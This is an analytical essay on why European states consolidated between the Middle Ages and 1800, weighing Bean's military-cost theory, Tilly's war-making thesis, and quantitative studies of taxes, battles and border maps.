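The argument starts from the Middle Ages, when armoured horsemen were the strongest force in the open but castles kept them from turning victories into conquests. Edward III of England won great battles at Crécy in 1346 and Poitiers in 1356, but Bean thought they gained him little in the first half of the Hundred Years War.

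Two changes weakened the lords who held the castles. Foot soldiers with pikes or longbows became able to stop a charge by knights, so a ruler needed a large infantry as well as a small cavalry. Siege guns then began to break the walls that a beaten lord could shelter behind.

Both changes raised the fixed cost of defence. Even the smallest useful pike force, like the smallest useful siege train, was expensive. A hundred pikemen were easy to surround, but a block of several thousand could face every direction at once, so a lord who could afford only a hundred got little for his money. Pikemen also had to train together, so a lord had to pay them for more than a few weeks' service.

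The minimum viable size of a state rose with the fixed cost of war, F. Lords below the new minimum lost their independence, and the rulers who absorbed them gained their taxpayers. Tax per head, t, also rose, because rulers needed the money and lords who could no longer shut their gates against the king found it harder to refuse a tax. Since t rose along with F, the minimum size rose proportionally less than the cost of war.

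Bean supported the timing with evidence that crown revenues grew quickly in the late fifteenth century. The sharpest rise was in Spain, where the royal treasury's income grew more than 27-fold, from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504. Better weapons can explain only part of that. Isabella of Castile, who came to the throne in 1474, won a civil war and recovered revenues that nobles had taken from the crown, so the 1470 figure comes from an unusually weak monarchy.

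The comparison between England and France gives weaker support to an argument from weapons. Bean estimates that the English crown's real revenue per head was perhaps three or four times the French crown's in the High Middle Ages, but only about a third higher at the start of the sixteenth century. French revenue per head had therefore grown two or three times as fast as English, which fits his timing. But the earlier gap is hard to attribute to weapons, because the two kingdoms fought with much the same ones and the English crown was much better at collecting money.

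Crown revenue also leaves out what everyone else spent on war. Bean warned that nobody knows how many men medieval kings and barons kept in their garrisons. When a king's professional soldiers replaced his barons' garrisons, royal spending rose even if the kingdom as a whole spent no more on war. Gennaioli and Voth consider a similar objection, that rulers were now paying cash for service that vassals had once supplied. They think it unlikely to explain the whole increase, because wars became more frequent and armies larger.

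Batchelder and Freudenberger (1983) gave a second version of the economic argument ten years after Bean. In *On the rational origins of the modern centralized state*, they treated the centralised state as a rational response to the expense of gunpowder warfare. Their account adds an emphasis on organisation, since guns need foundries, powder stores, transport and trained crews, and one authority can run these more cheaply than many. It has the same weakness as Bean's, because a league of towns could also own a foundry.

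### Larger armies and the military revolution

Historians usually call the growth of early modern armies the military revolution, a term Michael Roberts introduced in a lecture published in 1956. He placed it between 1560 and 1660 and thought it began with tactics. He argued that infantry who fired in ranks needed constant drill, that drilled soldiers were too valuable to dismiss every winter, and that rulers with standing armies could plan larger campaigns. Geoffrey Parker later gave the most weight to the bastioned fortress, because besieging and garrisoning such places took so many men, and extended the period to about 1500–1800.

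According to Parker's best-known figures, the Spanish army grew from about 20,000 men in the 1470s to 300,000 in the 1630s, and the French army from 40,000 to 400,000 by the early 1700s. Such figures depend heavily on whether one counts the men a king had on paper or those who turned up. Gennaioli and Voth use figures that put the French army at only 224,000 in 1700. Their totals, which include sailors, also show that growth was far from universal.

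| Soldiers and sailors, thousands | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 66 | 191 | 188 |
| France | 57 | 342 | 268 |
| Spain | 163 | 63 | 126 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |
| Dutch Republic | – | 176 | 49 |
| Prussia | – | 37 | 181 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140 | 160 | 150 |

The Dutch Republic had fewer than two million people in 1700, yet its forces were nearly as large as England's, because its people were rich and its government was good at taxing them and borrowing from them. On a simple reading of Bean, it was too small to compete at that level.

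Historians disagree about when the military revolution took place. Clifford Rogers sees several revolutions, beginning with infantry in the fourteenth century and artillery in the fifteenth, while Jeremy Black thinks the more important changes came after 1660. The dates matter because Bean's argument implies that weapons changed before states did. The changes in infantry and siege guns came early enough that they could explain the rise in royal revenues in the late fifteenth century, but the growth of standing armies came too late, because kings were already collecting much more money before they had such armies to pay for.

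### Tilly on war, extraction and administration

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares early European governments with protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people to reduce it, and kings often did something similar when they started wars and taxed their subjects for defence. Tilly took part of his economic argument from the historian Frederic Lane, who thought that the use of force had large economies of scale and therefore tended towards monopoly.

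In Tilly's illustration of Lane's model, a prince spends 50 units of money keeping out foreign enemies and controlling his subjects, collects 75 in taxes, and keeps the remaining 25 as profit. A merchant who pays 10 of those 75 also gains if a foreign competitor has to pay his own prince 15 for the same access to markets. Merchants may therefore prefer an efficient prince to an incompetent one, and some may pay their taxes willingly.

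Tilly distinguished four activities of rulers. War making removes a ruler's rivals outside his territory, and state making removes those inside it. Protection deals with his supporters' enemies, and extraction raises the money for the other three. A ruler who wants to beat a neighbour needs money quickly, so he plunders, sells property or forces rich subjects to lend to him. These methods can't last, because property runs out and lenders hide or leave.

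In the longer run a ruler needs regular taxes and people willing to lend against them, and collecting those taxes takes assessors, collectors, accounts and courts. These offices remain when the war ends, so the ruler begins his next war able to raise more than before. His neighbours have to raise more too or risk losing, and the process repeats. Rulers seldom foresaw the result. According to Tilly, they were trying to win wars, and the national state was a by-product.

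Disarming the great lords was part of this. The Tudor monarchs broke up English nobles' bands of armed men, demolished their fortresses, and discouraged tenants from fighting for them. But no king had enough officials to replace the lords altogether. Tilly argues that every European government before the French Revolution relied on local magnates to rule for it, and that kings kept them loyal with tax exemptions, honours and payments from the treasury.

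The budgets are consistent with his emphasis on war. In figures that Eloranta and Hoffman collected, defence took between 75 and 91 per cent of Prussian spending in the decades from 1711 to 1800, and between 62 and 89 per cent of English spending in the years they list from 1690 to 1800. Average French spending on the army rose from 99 million livres a year in 1672–1678 to 218 million in 1708–1714, partly because the livre lost value.

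Conquest could help pay for war, but not automatically. When Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, it replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials and more than doubled the province's yield. During the Seven Years War (1756–1763), according to Gennaioli and Voth, Frederick the Great covered between a third and a half of his costs with money from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania. Both gains depended on existing tax systems.

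### Three paths to the national state

How rulers raised men and money for war depended on the resources available to them. In his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly described three paths. On the *coercion-intensive* path, rulers of poor farming countries with few towns, such as Russia, took men and produce directly by force, and built large bureaucracies or relied on armed landlords to do it. On the *capital-intensive* path, rulers in rich trading regions made agreements with merchants, who lent them money to hire soldiers and ships. Venice, Genoa and the Dutch Republic took this path and had little central administration.

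Tilly called the third path *capitalised coercion*. France and England had cities to tax and borrow from and a large countryside that supplied soldiers, and their rulers drew capitalists and landlords into the same state. For a time, a rich city could match a large kingdom by hiring foreign soldiers. Once the largest powers kept standing armies raised mostly from their own subjects, hiring soldiers at short notice was no longer enough. Coercion-intensive states had soldiers but lacked the cash and credit to keep them in the field. States with both soldiers and money had the advantage, and Tilly thought the others had to become more like them or disappear.

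The Dutch figures in the table fit this account. The republic's forces shrank from 176,000 in 1700 to 49,000 in 1780, while England and France kept very large forces and Prussia and Austria built them. Russia fits less well, because it was rural and had few bankers, yet its 427,000 soldiers and sailors in 1780 were more than any other state in the data had. Poland was also rural, but it lost its independence to its neighbours by 1795. The contrast suggests that rulers who took the coercive path could succeed if they controlled their nobles. Poland's kings did not, because a single member of the assembly of nobles could block its decisions.

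Karaman and Pamuk (2013) compared tax revenues in twelve European states between 1500 and 1800. War tended to strengthen the state more under representative government in urban economies, and more under authoritarian government in rural ones. This is reasonable evidence that different routes worked in different settings, and it counts somewhat against the idea that one mixture was best everywhere.

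Technology has a smaller part in Tilly's theory than in Bean's. In Tilly's account, the price of artillery and the attractions of court life were among the things that helped kings disarm their nobles. Venice and Russia could buy similar guns and still become very different states, because their rulers had to raise the money from different people on different terms. Tilly also argues that popular resistance forced rulers to bargain, offering protection and accepting limits on their power in return for taxes. Bean's fixed costs do not explain this bargaining.

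Tilly admitted that his essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". Its largest gap, which Bean's theory tries to fill, is what besides frequent war produces strong centralised states. Frequent war cannot be enough, because medieval kings and the rulers of precolonial Bali fought constantly without producing such states.

### When war discourages taxation

Gennaioli and Voth built a model to explain why war strengthened states in some periods and not in others. Two rulers each decide how much tax collection to take over from local lords, who otherwise keep the proceeds. The first districts give way easily and later ones resist, so raising revenue R costs the ruler cR². c is larger in a divided country, where lords, languages or old provincial privileges make tax collection harder to take over. A ruler who expects peace collects the revenue in two periods, so he gains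 2R − cR², which is largest when R = 1/c.

War breaks out with probability θ. If it does, each ruler spends his first-period revenue on fighting, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second period. The chance of winning follows the contest formula, with revenue in place of resources and an exponent λ in place of m, so λ measures how decisive money is.

War can make a ruler less willing to tax. In peace, an extra coin of revenue is worth 2 to him, one in each period. If war comes, he spends the first coin on the army. Against an equal rival he keeps the second only half the time, which makes it worth 1/2. The extra coin also improves his odds of taking everything, which adds λ/2. War therefore makes revenue more attractive only if 1/2 + λ/2 is more than 2, which means λ above 3. With two equal rulers, each ends up with

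R = (1/c)·[1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

If each ruler would collect 100 in peacetime and the chance of war is one half, revenue falls to 75 at λ = 1 and rises to 125 at λ = 5. Frequent war with cheap, unpredictable armies should therefore leave states weaker than peace would, because rulers gain little from building a tax system that an enemy has a good chance of seizing.

When countries are unequal and λ is high, this formula may have no stable solution, so Gennaioli and Voth use a simpler rule in which each extra unit of revenue adds a fixed amount to the chance of winning. The table applies their rule to a cohesive country that would raise 100 in lasting peace and a more divided one that would raise 90, again with an even chance of war.

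| Chance of winning gained from 10 extra units of revenue | Cohesive country's revenue | Divided country's revenue | Cohesive country's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger of war | 100 | 90 | – |
| 4 percentage points | 78 | 69 | 54% |
| 8 percentage points | 104 | 88 | 63% |
| 9 percentage points | 114 | 95 | 67% |

When money matters little in war, the danger of war reduces both countries' taxes. When it matters more, the cohesive country's ruler taxes more heavily than he would in peace, while the divided country's ruler still holds back. When it matters enough, both build up their tax systems, but the gap between them is wider than it would have been without war. If the divided country also gets less fighting power for its money, its revenue can fall as money becomes more important, because its ruler expects to lose and stops trying to compete.

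In the model, λ also affects who starts wars. If money hardly affects the result, the poorer ruler attacks because he has a fair chance of taking a richer country's revenue. On average, such wars move resources from larger states to smaller ones and keep the region fragmented. When money decides wars, the richer ruler attacks and the large states grow. A change in λ could therefore consolidate a region even if wars became no more frequent.

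### The evidence from 374 battles

Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 and matched them with the tax revenues of the two sides. Until about 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger lead in revenue did not help. Afterwards the richer side won more often, especially when its lead was larger.

The statistical test supports this result less strongly than the graph does. Only 257 battles had the necessary data. Across these, a typical increase in the richer side's lead (one standard deviation) raised its chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 per cent, while a larger population made no reliable difference. But only 38 of the battles in the comparison date from before 1650, against 215 after it. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 in the early group and 0.62 in the later one, with standard errors of about 0.4 and 0.3, so the true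 effects could easily be the same. Taken by itself, the later estimate passes only a lenient test of significance. Money probably helped after 1650, but we cannot be confident from these battles that it helped more than before.

Battles are also an odd place to look for the effect of money in this period. Roger Boyle, a soldier writing in the 1670s whom Gennaioli and Voth quote, counted twenty sieges for every battle. A rich state could lose several battles, replace its men and win the war, as the Soviet Union's losses at Kursk suggest for a later period. Generals who expected to lose would also have avoided battle, which could hide some of the advantage of being rich.

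Tax revenues diverged much more. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as revenue per head in days of an urban worker's wage. In England it rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. If soldiers' pay follows wages, the formula N = F/t implies that England in 1780 could afford the same army as the Ottoman Empire with about a tenth of the people. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and about 5 per cent of it by 1780.

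The divided countries fell behind roughly when the theory predicts. Before 1650, tax pressure fell from one fifty-year period to the next in none of the cohesive cases and 12.5 per cent of the divided ones. After 1650, it fell in 12.5 per cent of the cohesive cases and 33 per cent of the divided ones. The regressions on tax revenue have only 53 observations, 19 of them from divided countries, so a few states such as Poland strongly affect the results. Even the divided countries raised more tax on average in periods when money was more useful in battle, though the increase was less than half as large as in the cohesive group. On average, then, they lagged behind rather than dropping out.

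To measure division, Gennaioli and Voth combined the number of states that had existed on a country's territory in 1300, its ethnic variety and its surface area. Including area suits a theory about the difficulty of ruling, since distance weakens a king's control, but it means that a large state counts as a divided one. They also found that no large state collected high taxes per head, so their evidence is stronger for cohesion than for size. A kingdom that grew by absorbing provinces with their own laws and parliaments could add to N and reduce t, as Spain did when it tried to extend Castile's taxes to other regions and provoked revolts.

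### Finance offices in the Holy Roman Empire

Most research of this kind concerns states that lasted long enough to leave good accounts. Tilly complained in 1975 that most European attempts to build a state had failed and that historians knew far more about the successes. *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity* (Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand, 2024) avoids much of this problem by following every territory in the Holy Roman Empire that ruled at least one city between 1400 and 1789. It traces the rulers of 2,382 cities year by year and identifies 636 territories, including the hundreds that vanished.

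Thirty-nine of these territories set up a *Chamber*, a permanent office that kept central accounts of the ruler's income and spending. Before that, local officials collected dues from the prince's lands and spent most of them locally. Princes short of cash pawned land to nobles and sometimes lost track of what they owned. In Albertine Saxony, about half of the prince's lands were in pawn around 1500. The earliest Chamber in the data, which Württemberg opened in 1521, had a master, six councillors, a secretary, a bookkeeper and four scribes.

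Distant wars helped to spread these offices. From 1530 the Empire made its princes collect taxes for campaigns against the Ottomans. Each territory owed a fixed share of a total that changed from one imperial assembly to the next, and a prince with good accounts could keep some of the money. Cantoni and colleagues found that territories were more likely to open a Chamber when these demands were heavier. The Ottoman campaigns never reached the territories they studied, so the demand for money seems to have encouraged territories to open Chambers even without an enemy at the border.

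Territories with a Chamber survived better. In an average year, a territory had a 0.13 per cent chance of disappearing through conflict and a 0.06 per cent chance of disappearing through sale, which together come to roughly one in six over a century. After a Chamber opened, the combined risk fell by 0.194 percentage points a year. That is as large as the whole average risk, yet Cantoni and colleagues elsewhere describe the fall as about 20 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Chambers made no difference to the risk that a ruling family would die out, as one would expect if they worked through money and arms.

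Territories grew slowly after opening a Chamber. After a century, a territory had about 27 per cent more cities under its sole rule than it would otherwise have had. It was also more compact, which made it cheaper to fortify. The share of its cities' boundaries that adjoined its other cities, rather than foreign territory, rose by 4.4 percentage points over the same century, compared with an average share of 11 per cent in territories without a Chamber.

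Rulers spent some of the money on construction, and cities under a centralised ruler gained more new fortifications and other military works. An attack raised a city's chance of changing hands that year by about 1.2 percentage points in territories without a Chamber, but by only 0.1 points in territories with one. Princes also spent money on peaceful expansion. After a Chamber opened, their daughters married into better-connected families, and these marriages could bring an inheritance generations later. Brandenburg gained Ducal Prussia this way in 1618, and paid the King of Poland 300,000 guilders to complete the acquisition.

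More than half of the largest tenth of territories in 1521 eventually had a Chamber, against 6 per cent of all territories, so some of the survivors may have been strong before they opened one. Cantoni and colleagues address this by comparing similar territories and by showing that size and compactness were not rising just before the Chambers opened. But some of their results disappear when they allow each territory its own long-run trend. There is good evidence that central accounts and consolidation went together, and fairly good evidence that the accounts came first.

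Their method also separates the effect of money from that of weapons better than Bean could. It compares territories in the same year, when they all faced the same guns and fortresses, so a general change in technology cannot explain why those with a Chamber did better. New weapons may still have made money more valuable to everyone. In Germany, however, money did not lead to the bargain that Tilly describes. Chambers mostly managed the prince's own lands and dues, which needed no consent from the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns, and over time the Chambers took over much of the assemblies' work.

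Keeping good accounts also had a fixed cost, which may be why most small territories did without them. In Albertine Saxony, yearly income from the tax on drinks rose by roughly a quarter after the Chamber opened, from about 21,000 guilders to 26,000. If an office like that cost 2,000 guilders a year and raised all revenue by a quarter, it would pay for itself only in a territory that already collected more than 8,000. A prince with fewer taxpayers than his neighbours would therefore also have had good reason to keep collecting taxes inefficiently.

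## What the records of European borders show

If the rising cost of war made small states too weak to last, the number of European states should have fallen between about 1450 and 1800. Any count depends on what one calls a state. Tilly put the number in 1490 at anywhere from 80 to 500, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), a blog essay that draws on his work. The essay gives an average of about 300,000 people per state, which implies about 200 states if the population was 60 million. The same population would average 750,000 people per state with 80 states and 120,000 with 500. By 1890 Europe had about 30 states, so the number had fallen by between 63 and 94 per cent.

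*A Millennium of European State Formation* (Stuurman, 1995) cites Tilly for a figure of more than 1,000 polities around 900–1000. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) reports his middle estimate of 200 states in 1500, falling to as few as 25 in 1918. By these estimates, about 80 per cent of the polities had disappeared by 1500, before armies had many guns that could break a good wall. These rough totals can't show when the fall happened or whether it was continuous.

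### Abramson's maps

For *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson replaced the estimates with maps of European states' borders from 1100 to 1790. He started from two digital atlases and added by hand the small principalities, bishoprics and free cities they left out.

He counted a polity as a state if it had most of the armed force in its territory. He judged this by whether it was free of foreign occupation, could tax, and had its own executive. Lübeck enters the data in 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes. Brittany counts as a state until the French crown absorbed it, although its dukes were formally the king's dependants. All the lands of one ruler count as one state, even if each kept its own laws and parliament. If a family divided its lands, each branch counts separately. The German county of Nassau was a single state from 1160. Two brothers split it in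 1255, and one of the halves split into three in 1303, making four states. Siegen, one of the four, then conquered two of the others, in 1328 and 1394.

The average state in these data grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790. But a few very large states such as Russia pull the average up, and for nearly the whole period more than three-quarters of states were smaller than average. Abramson therefore looked at the median, the size of the state in the middle of the ranking, and used logarithms to reduce the influence of the largest states. The median of the logged sizes fell from 9.62 in 1100 to 5.67 in 1790, which is equivalent to a fall from about 15,100 square kilometres to 290, the area of a square 17 kilometres across.

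That fall in state size was already under way across Europe in the twelfth century, long before cannon. Abramson began in 1100 because earlier documents for many small states are too poor. If the documents kept improving after that, part of the later fall may come from small states that existed earlier but left no record.

The differences between regions are more informative. Abramson separated an urban core (modern Germany, the Low Countries and northern Italy) from the rest of Europe. In both, the number of states rose until the early thirteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with a steady fall from 1,000. In the core, the number kept rising and states kept getting smaller. Elsewhere, the number levelled off and then began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and the average state began to grow in the early sixteenth. The timing outside the core fits the military argument fairly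 well, though the fall in numbers began slightly before good siege guns were available.

This fits Tilly's account, in which the central band of city-states and principalities consolidated only after 1790. It is harder to reconcile with Bean's, because the fixed costs of pikemen and cannon should have ruined small rulers on the Rhine as surely as those in Spain.

Abramson also estimated how long states lasted and found that larger states were more likely to disappear than smaller ones. Among states that had survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Both were fairly small, because even the 75th percentile was below the average size, so the example doesn't compare a state as large as France with one as small as Siena. The estimate also doesn't distinguish between states that disappeared through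 conquest and those that disappeared through dynastic marriage.

### Towns, wheat and hired soldiers

Abramson explains the small states of the core by their wealth. Before the French Revolution, he argues, a government could hire soldiers as well as buy guns, so a rich city did not need a large population. Fifteenth-century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France and more than double England's. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War had about 14,000. These examples are good evidence for the Middle Ages, but the two armies are more than 150 years apart, and all the figures date from before armies grew much larger.

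To test the link between towns and small states, Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and compared each square's urban population with the number of states in it. Squares with larger urban populations had more states, but this could be because independent states made their towns grow. He therefore used an instrument, meaning something that affected the size of towns but did not otherwise affect states. His instrument was the difference between the local temperature and the best temperature for wheat, estimated for each century from climate records. Good wheat land could feed people who did not farm, and rulers could not change the temperature.

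Abramson estimates that doubling a square's urban population added between 0.4 and 0.9 of a state, using only the differences in urban population that the climate accounts for. His model uses the logarithm of population, so the effect of a doubling is probably nearer 0.26 to 0.6. That is still quite large, because some squares had many times the urban population of others.

The argument is weakest in assuming that climate affected states only through towns. A good wheat harvest also gave rural lords more to tax, fed passing armies and made land more worth conquering. Abramson answers that grain markets were mostly local and that the surplus went to towns. He also compared each square with itself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about its location, and calculated that the result would hold even if climate had a direct effect up to 36 per cent as large as the effect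 of towns. The evidence that towns encouraged small states is therefore good, though not conclusive. It doesn't show how the towns kept their independence, which walls could explain as plausibly as hired soldiers.

### Matching borders to wars

Abramson's data don't record wars, so Cederman and colleagues matched his borders for 1490 to 1790, recorded every five years, to a catalogue of 346 wars between states. When one state gained land from another, they counted the gain as due to war if the two had just fought on opposite sides, and otherwise as peaceful.

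The number of states fell from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, a much smaller change than Tilly's estimates suggest. Cederman and colleagues preferred to measure *territorial concentration*, the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state. It equals the sum of the squares of each state's share of the land. Concentration rose from 0.09, the value for eleven equal states, to 0.23, which is between the values for four and five equal states.

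Russia probably accounts for a large part of the increase. The European part of today's Russia covers about 40 per cent of the continent, and a state with that share adds 0.16 to the concentration on its own. Some of Russia's growth was into land recorded as belonging to no state, such as steppe where nomads lived, so it raised the concentration without reducing the number of states.

The great powers differed in how much of their expansion came through war. Prussia and Russia grew mostly through war. The Habsburgs gained much of their early territory by marriage and most of their later territory by fighting the Ottomans. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war after 1490, though war's share rises if the count starts in the early fifteenth century, when France was driving out the English. The peaceful category is broad enough to include Lorraine, which passed to France in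 1766 under a settlement that had ended a European war three decades earlier.

These powers were the winners, so Cederman and colleagues also ran regressions on all the states. Larger states gained more land than smaller ones, and the difference was greater in wartime. States that had already conquered a lot tended to conquer more. But when the regression compared each country only with itself at other times, this effect became too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps some states kept expanding for lasting reasons, such as weak neighbours, and not because each conquest gave them the resources for the next.

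The results for losses were weaker still. States lost more land in wartime than in peacetime, but small states did not lose more than large ones, partly because a state of 290 square kilometres can't lose 10,000. Past defeats barely predicted further losses.

The results for disappearance are clearer, and they explain much of Abramson's finding about survival. Cederman and colleagues confirmed that larger states were more likely to disappear overall. But they found that small states disappeared far more often than large ones in wartime, while large states disappeared more often in peacetime.

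For their most detailed test they compared pairs of states. More than 200 states gave over three million combinations of a pair and a five-year period. Land passed from the smaller state to the larger much faster in wartime than in peacetime. States that had previously gained land by war gained more, and this time the result held even when each pair was compared only with itself. It also held when they left out Prussia and Russia, and when they allowed for each country's urban population. These results give reasonable support to accounts of rulers who lived by taking land from weaker neighbours.

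The pairs do not prove that war caused the expansion. Rulers often went to war because they saw land they could take, so a neighbour's weakness could explain both the war and the gain. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that they see no way to separate cause from effect for the whole process. But they found that most war-related gains appeared in peace treaties, which at least links those gains to the wars.

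For later years they used one of the atlases, which runs to 2003 and draws some borders differently. Territorial concentration jumped during the Napoleonic Wars and stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century. It fell to about 0.22 after the First World War, and after the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia it was 0.17, about the level of the early seventeenth century. War and expansion remained very strongly linked between 1790 and 1915. After that, wars both built empires and broke them up.

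### How the typical state can shrink while a few grow

From the same borders, Abramson found that the typical state became smaller, and Cederman and colleagues found that Europe became more concentrated. These findings are compatible. If a continent has 100 equal states, and 50 of them unite while the other 50 each split in two, one state holds half the land and the typical state is half its former size.

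| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 100 | 101 |
| Average size | 1 | 0.99 |
| Median size | 1 | 0.5 |
| Territorial concentration | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The median halves because 100 of the 101 states are now small. Concentration rises from 0.01 to 0.25 because one state holds half of the land. The number of states and their average size barely change, so someone who looked only at those would miss the change.

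The disagreement is therefore partly about which measure suits each theory. Bean's argument was about the smallest state that could survive, and the median size and number of states are reasonable tests of it. If weapons had raised the minimum viable size everywhere, hundreds of tiny German territories should not have lasted until 1790. Tilly's argument was also about rulers accumulating power by winning wars. Concentration is a better test of that, because a king whose neighbour held half the continent would have cared little that the other half had split into more states.

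The count also depends on how the Holy Roman Empire is classified. Abramson treated almost all of its tiny members as independent. They had their own taxes and soldiers, but they shared imperial courts, and many relied on the Empire or on rivalry between larger powers for their safety. Counting the Empire as a single state would remove most of the small polities from the map, but it would be hard to reconcile with the Thirty Years' War, in which members fought each other and allied with foreign kings.

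### Inheritance and marriage

Some scholars accept that the number of states fell but deny that war was the main cause. Gorski and Sharma, in *Beyond the Tilly Thesis*, ask why the number of sovereign states in western Europe declined "so radically". Cederman and colleagues summarise their answer as "dynastic consolidation". In this account, monarchs cared more about extending their family line than about enlarging a territory, and large states were mostly a side effect. Sharma, in *Kinship, Property, and Authority*, goes further and argues that consolidation followed directly from the rules of succession.

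Inheritance rules determine whether states can split when a ruler dies. If a ruler divides his land among his sons, as the counts of Nassau did, the number of states can rise every generation. Under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits everything, lands no longer divide at a death but can still combine when a family dies out and a relative inherits. If 100 ruling families follow primogeniture, and in each generation one in twenty has no heir and its lands pass to another ruler, about 60 families remain after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, even without any wars.

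Europe's fall from 263 states to 215 would need a much lower rate, a net loss of 2 per cent per generation. The number of states alone therefore gives very little support to a theory of war, though this doesn't show that inheritance caused the fall.

Inheritance may also explain part of the rise in concentration, which was steepest in the early sixteenth century, when Charles of Habsburg inherited his grandparents' lands. Under Abramson's rule about a common executive, Spain and the Austrian lands count as one state for part of the period, though most people there lived under the same laws and local assemblies as before.

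Cederman and colleagues reply that marriage and war were not really alternatives. Many dynastic marriages were agreed in peace treaties, and rulers considered the military balance when choosing matches. They add that distance and, after the Reformation, religion limited whom a ruler could marry, and that provinces gained by treaty often kept privileges that reduced what a king could take from them. Gorski and Sharma report that the number of dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610, but conquest could have caused some of the decline.

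Hungary shows how hard it is to separate gains by war from gains by marriage. In 1526 its young king died without children at the Battle of Mohács, fighting the Ottomans. His death gave Ferdinand of Habsburg, who had married the king's sister, the chance to claim the throne. The Habsburgs had not fought Hungary, so a method that counts a gain as military only when the two states were on opposite sides of a war would classify this one as peaceful.

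### Popes and emperors

Abramson attributed the small states of central Europe to their towns. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues in *Tilly Goes to Church* that these states also resulted from deliberate choices, and that political fragmentation was closely associated with conflict involving the papacy.

The medieval popes had good reason to fear the German emperors, because an emperor who controlled northern Italy and Sicily as well as Germany would have surrounded the pope's own lands. Popes excommunicated emperors, called on their subjects to desert them, and paid for wars against them. In the 1260s the papacy backed Charles of Anjou, who took Sicily and destroyed what was left of the Hohenstaufen dynasty. While emperors fought in Italy, German princes and Italian cities took over the powers of government, which gave them reason to stop later emperors from taking those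 powers back. Kings of England and France, who threatened the popes less, were freer to build central governments.

*Tilly Goes to Church*, a summary of the research on the blog Broadstreet, reports that conflict with the papacy was associated with more fragmentation in the medieval period, but with less in the early modern period, when the popes had lost much of their power. Wars between secular rulers had no such association with fragmentation in the Middle Ages. In the early modern period they were associated with more of it, the reverse of what a simple version of the bellicist theory predicts.

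In this last result, fragmentation may have caused the wars, because an area with many states has many borders to fight over. Great powers also fought many of their wars in Germany, Italy and the Low Countries but often gained land elsewhere, so a battle in the Rhineland could help a king of France or Sweden gain territory while the Rhineland stayed divided. The association between papal conflict and fragmentation has a similar weakness, because emperors had trouble controlling Italy for other reasons too, including the Alps.

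The papal and urban explanations are fairly compatible. The popes' allies included rich cities that wanted to be free of the emperor, and the cities' money made those alliances valuable. Neither explanation depends on weapons, but both need a reason why an emperor or king couldn't take the cities later.

### War in general and weapons in particular

None of these datasets records which weapons the two sides used. Cederman and colleagues' regressions count a war the same whether the winner brought siege guns or a few hundred horsemen. The results are therefore evidence that war helped large states grow, but they can't show whether cannon, bastions or drill contributed.

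Changes over time give some indirect evidence. Cederman and colleagues found the link between war and expansion in every century from 1400, and it tended to grow stronger. Better guns could explain this, but so could standing armies, heavier taxes, or the larger size of earlier winners. The link also existed in the fifteenth century, though few rulers had good siege guns for much of that time.

Abramson came closer to testing weapons directly. He let the effect of size on survival vary between fifty-year or hundred-year periods and found no reliable change during the military revolution. But his test combines conquest with peaceful disappearance, which had opposite relationships with size. A better test would look only at states that disappeared in wartime. If siege guns mattered, small states should have been at a greater disadvantage after about 1450, and that disadvantage should have shrunk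 after 1525 for those that could afford bastions. The evidence on fortifications shows where states built the new walls, but it does not connect the walls to who won or lost each war.

The border data also can't be used to measure the returns to scale in war. Cederman and colleagues measured relative size with logarithms because they assumed that, before railways, each additional province added less strength than the last. Distance and bad roads make that assumption reasonable, but their results can't test it because it is built into their measure.

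The urban core is the hardest region to reconcile with the argument that new weapons favored large states. Its towns were rich, its gunsmiths were among the best in Europe, and Italian engineers developed the bastioned fortress there. Yet small states lasted longest in this region. Either the new fortresses protected them, partly as castles once had, or the price of the new weapons mattered less than Bean believed.

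## Why gunpowder did not unify Europe

Guns originated in China and spread across Eurasia. As Hoffman points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians all had early access to the weapons Europeans used. Yet in 1600 China was one state, three dynasties ruled most of the land between the Balkans and Bengal, and Europe had more than 200 states, including the small states of the Rhineland and northern Italy.

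The state of Qin first unified China in 221 BC, some 1,500 years before anyone had guns, so guns can't have been the cause. China did not stay united afterwards. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,142 years of unity between 221 BC and 1911, and *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 1,418, which are 54 and 67 per cent of the period. Periods of disunity became much shorter after about 1300, soon after guns came into use. But according to Ko and colleagues, Chinese historians often credit stronger institutions, such as the civil service examinations, which weakened powerful local families.

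Historians often call the Ottoman Empire, Safavid Persia and Mughal India the *gunpowder empires*. Marshall Hodgson and William McNeill popularized the idea, which is close to Bean's argument about the cost of siege guns. The idea fits some conquests better than others. The Ottomans took Constantinople with guns, but they already ruled much of the Balkans and Anatolia. The Safavids conquered Persia mostly with tribal cavalry, and in 1514 they lost the Battle of Chaldiran to an Ottoman army that had many more guns.

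### Mountains and fertile land

In 1997 Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. More than a third of China south of the Great Wall lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

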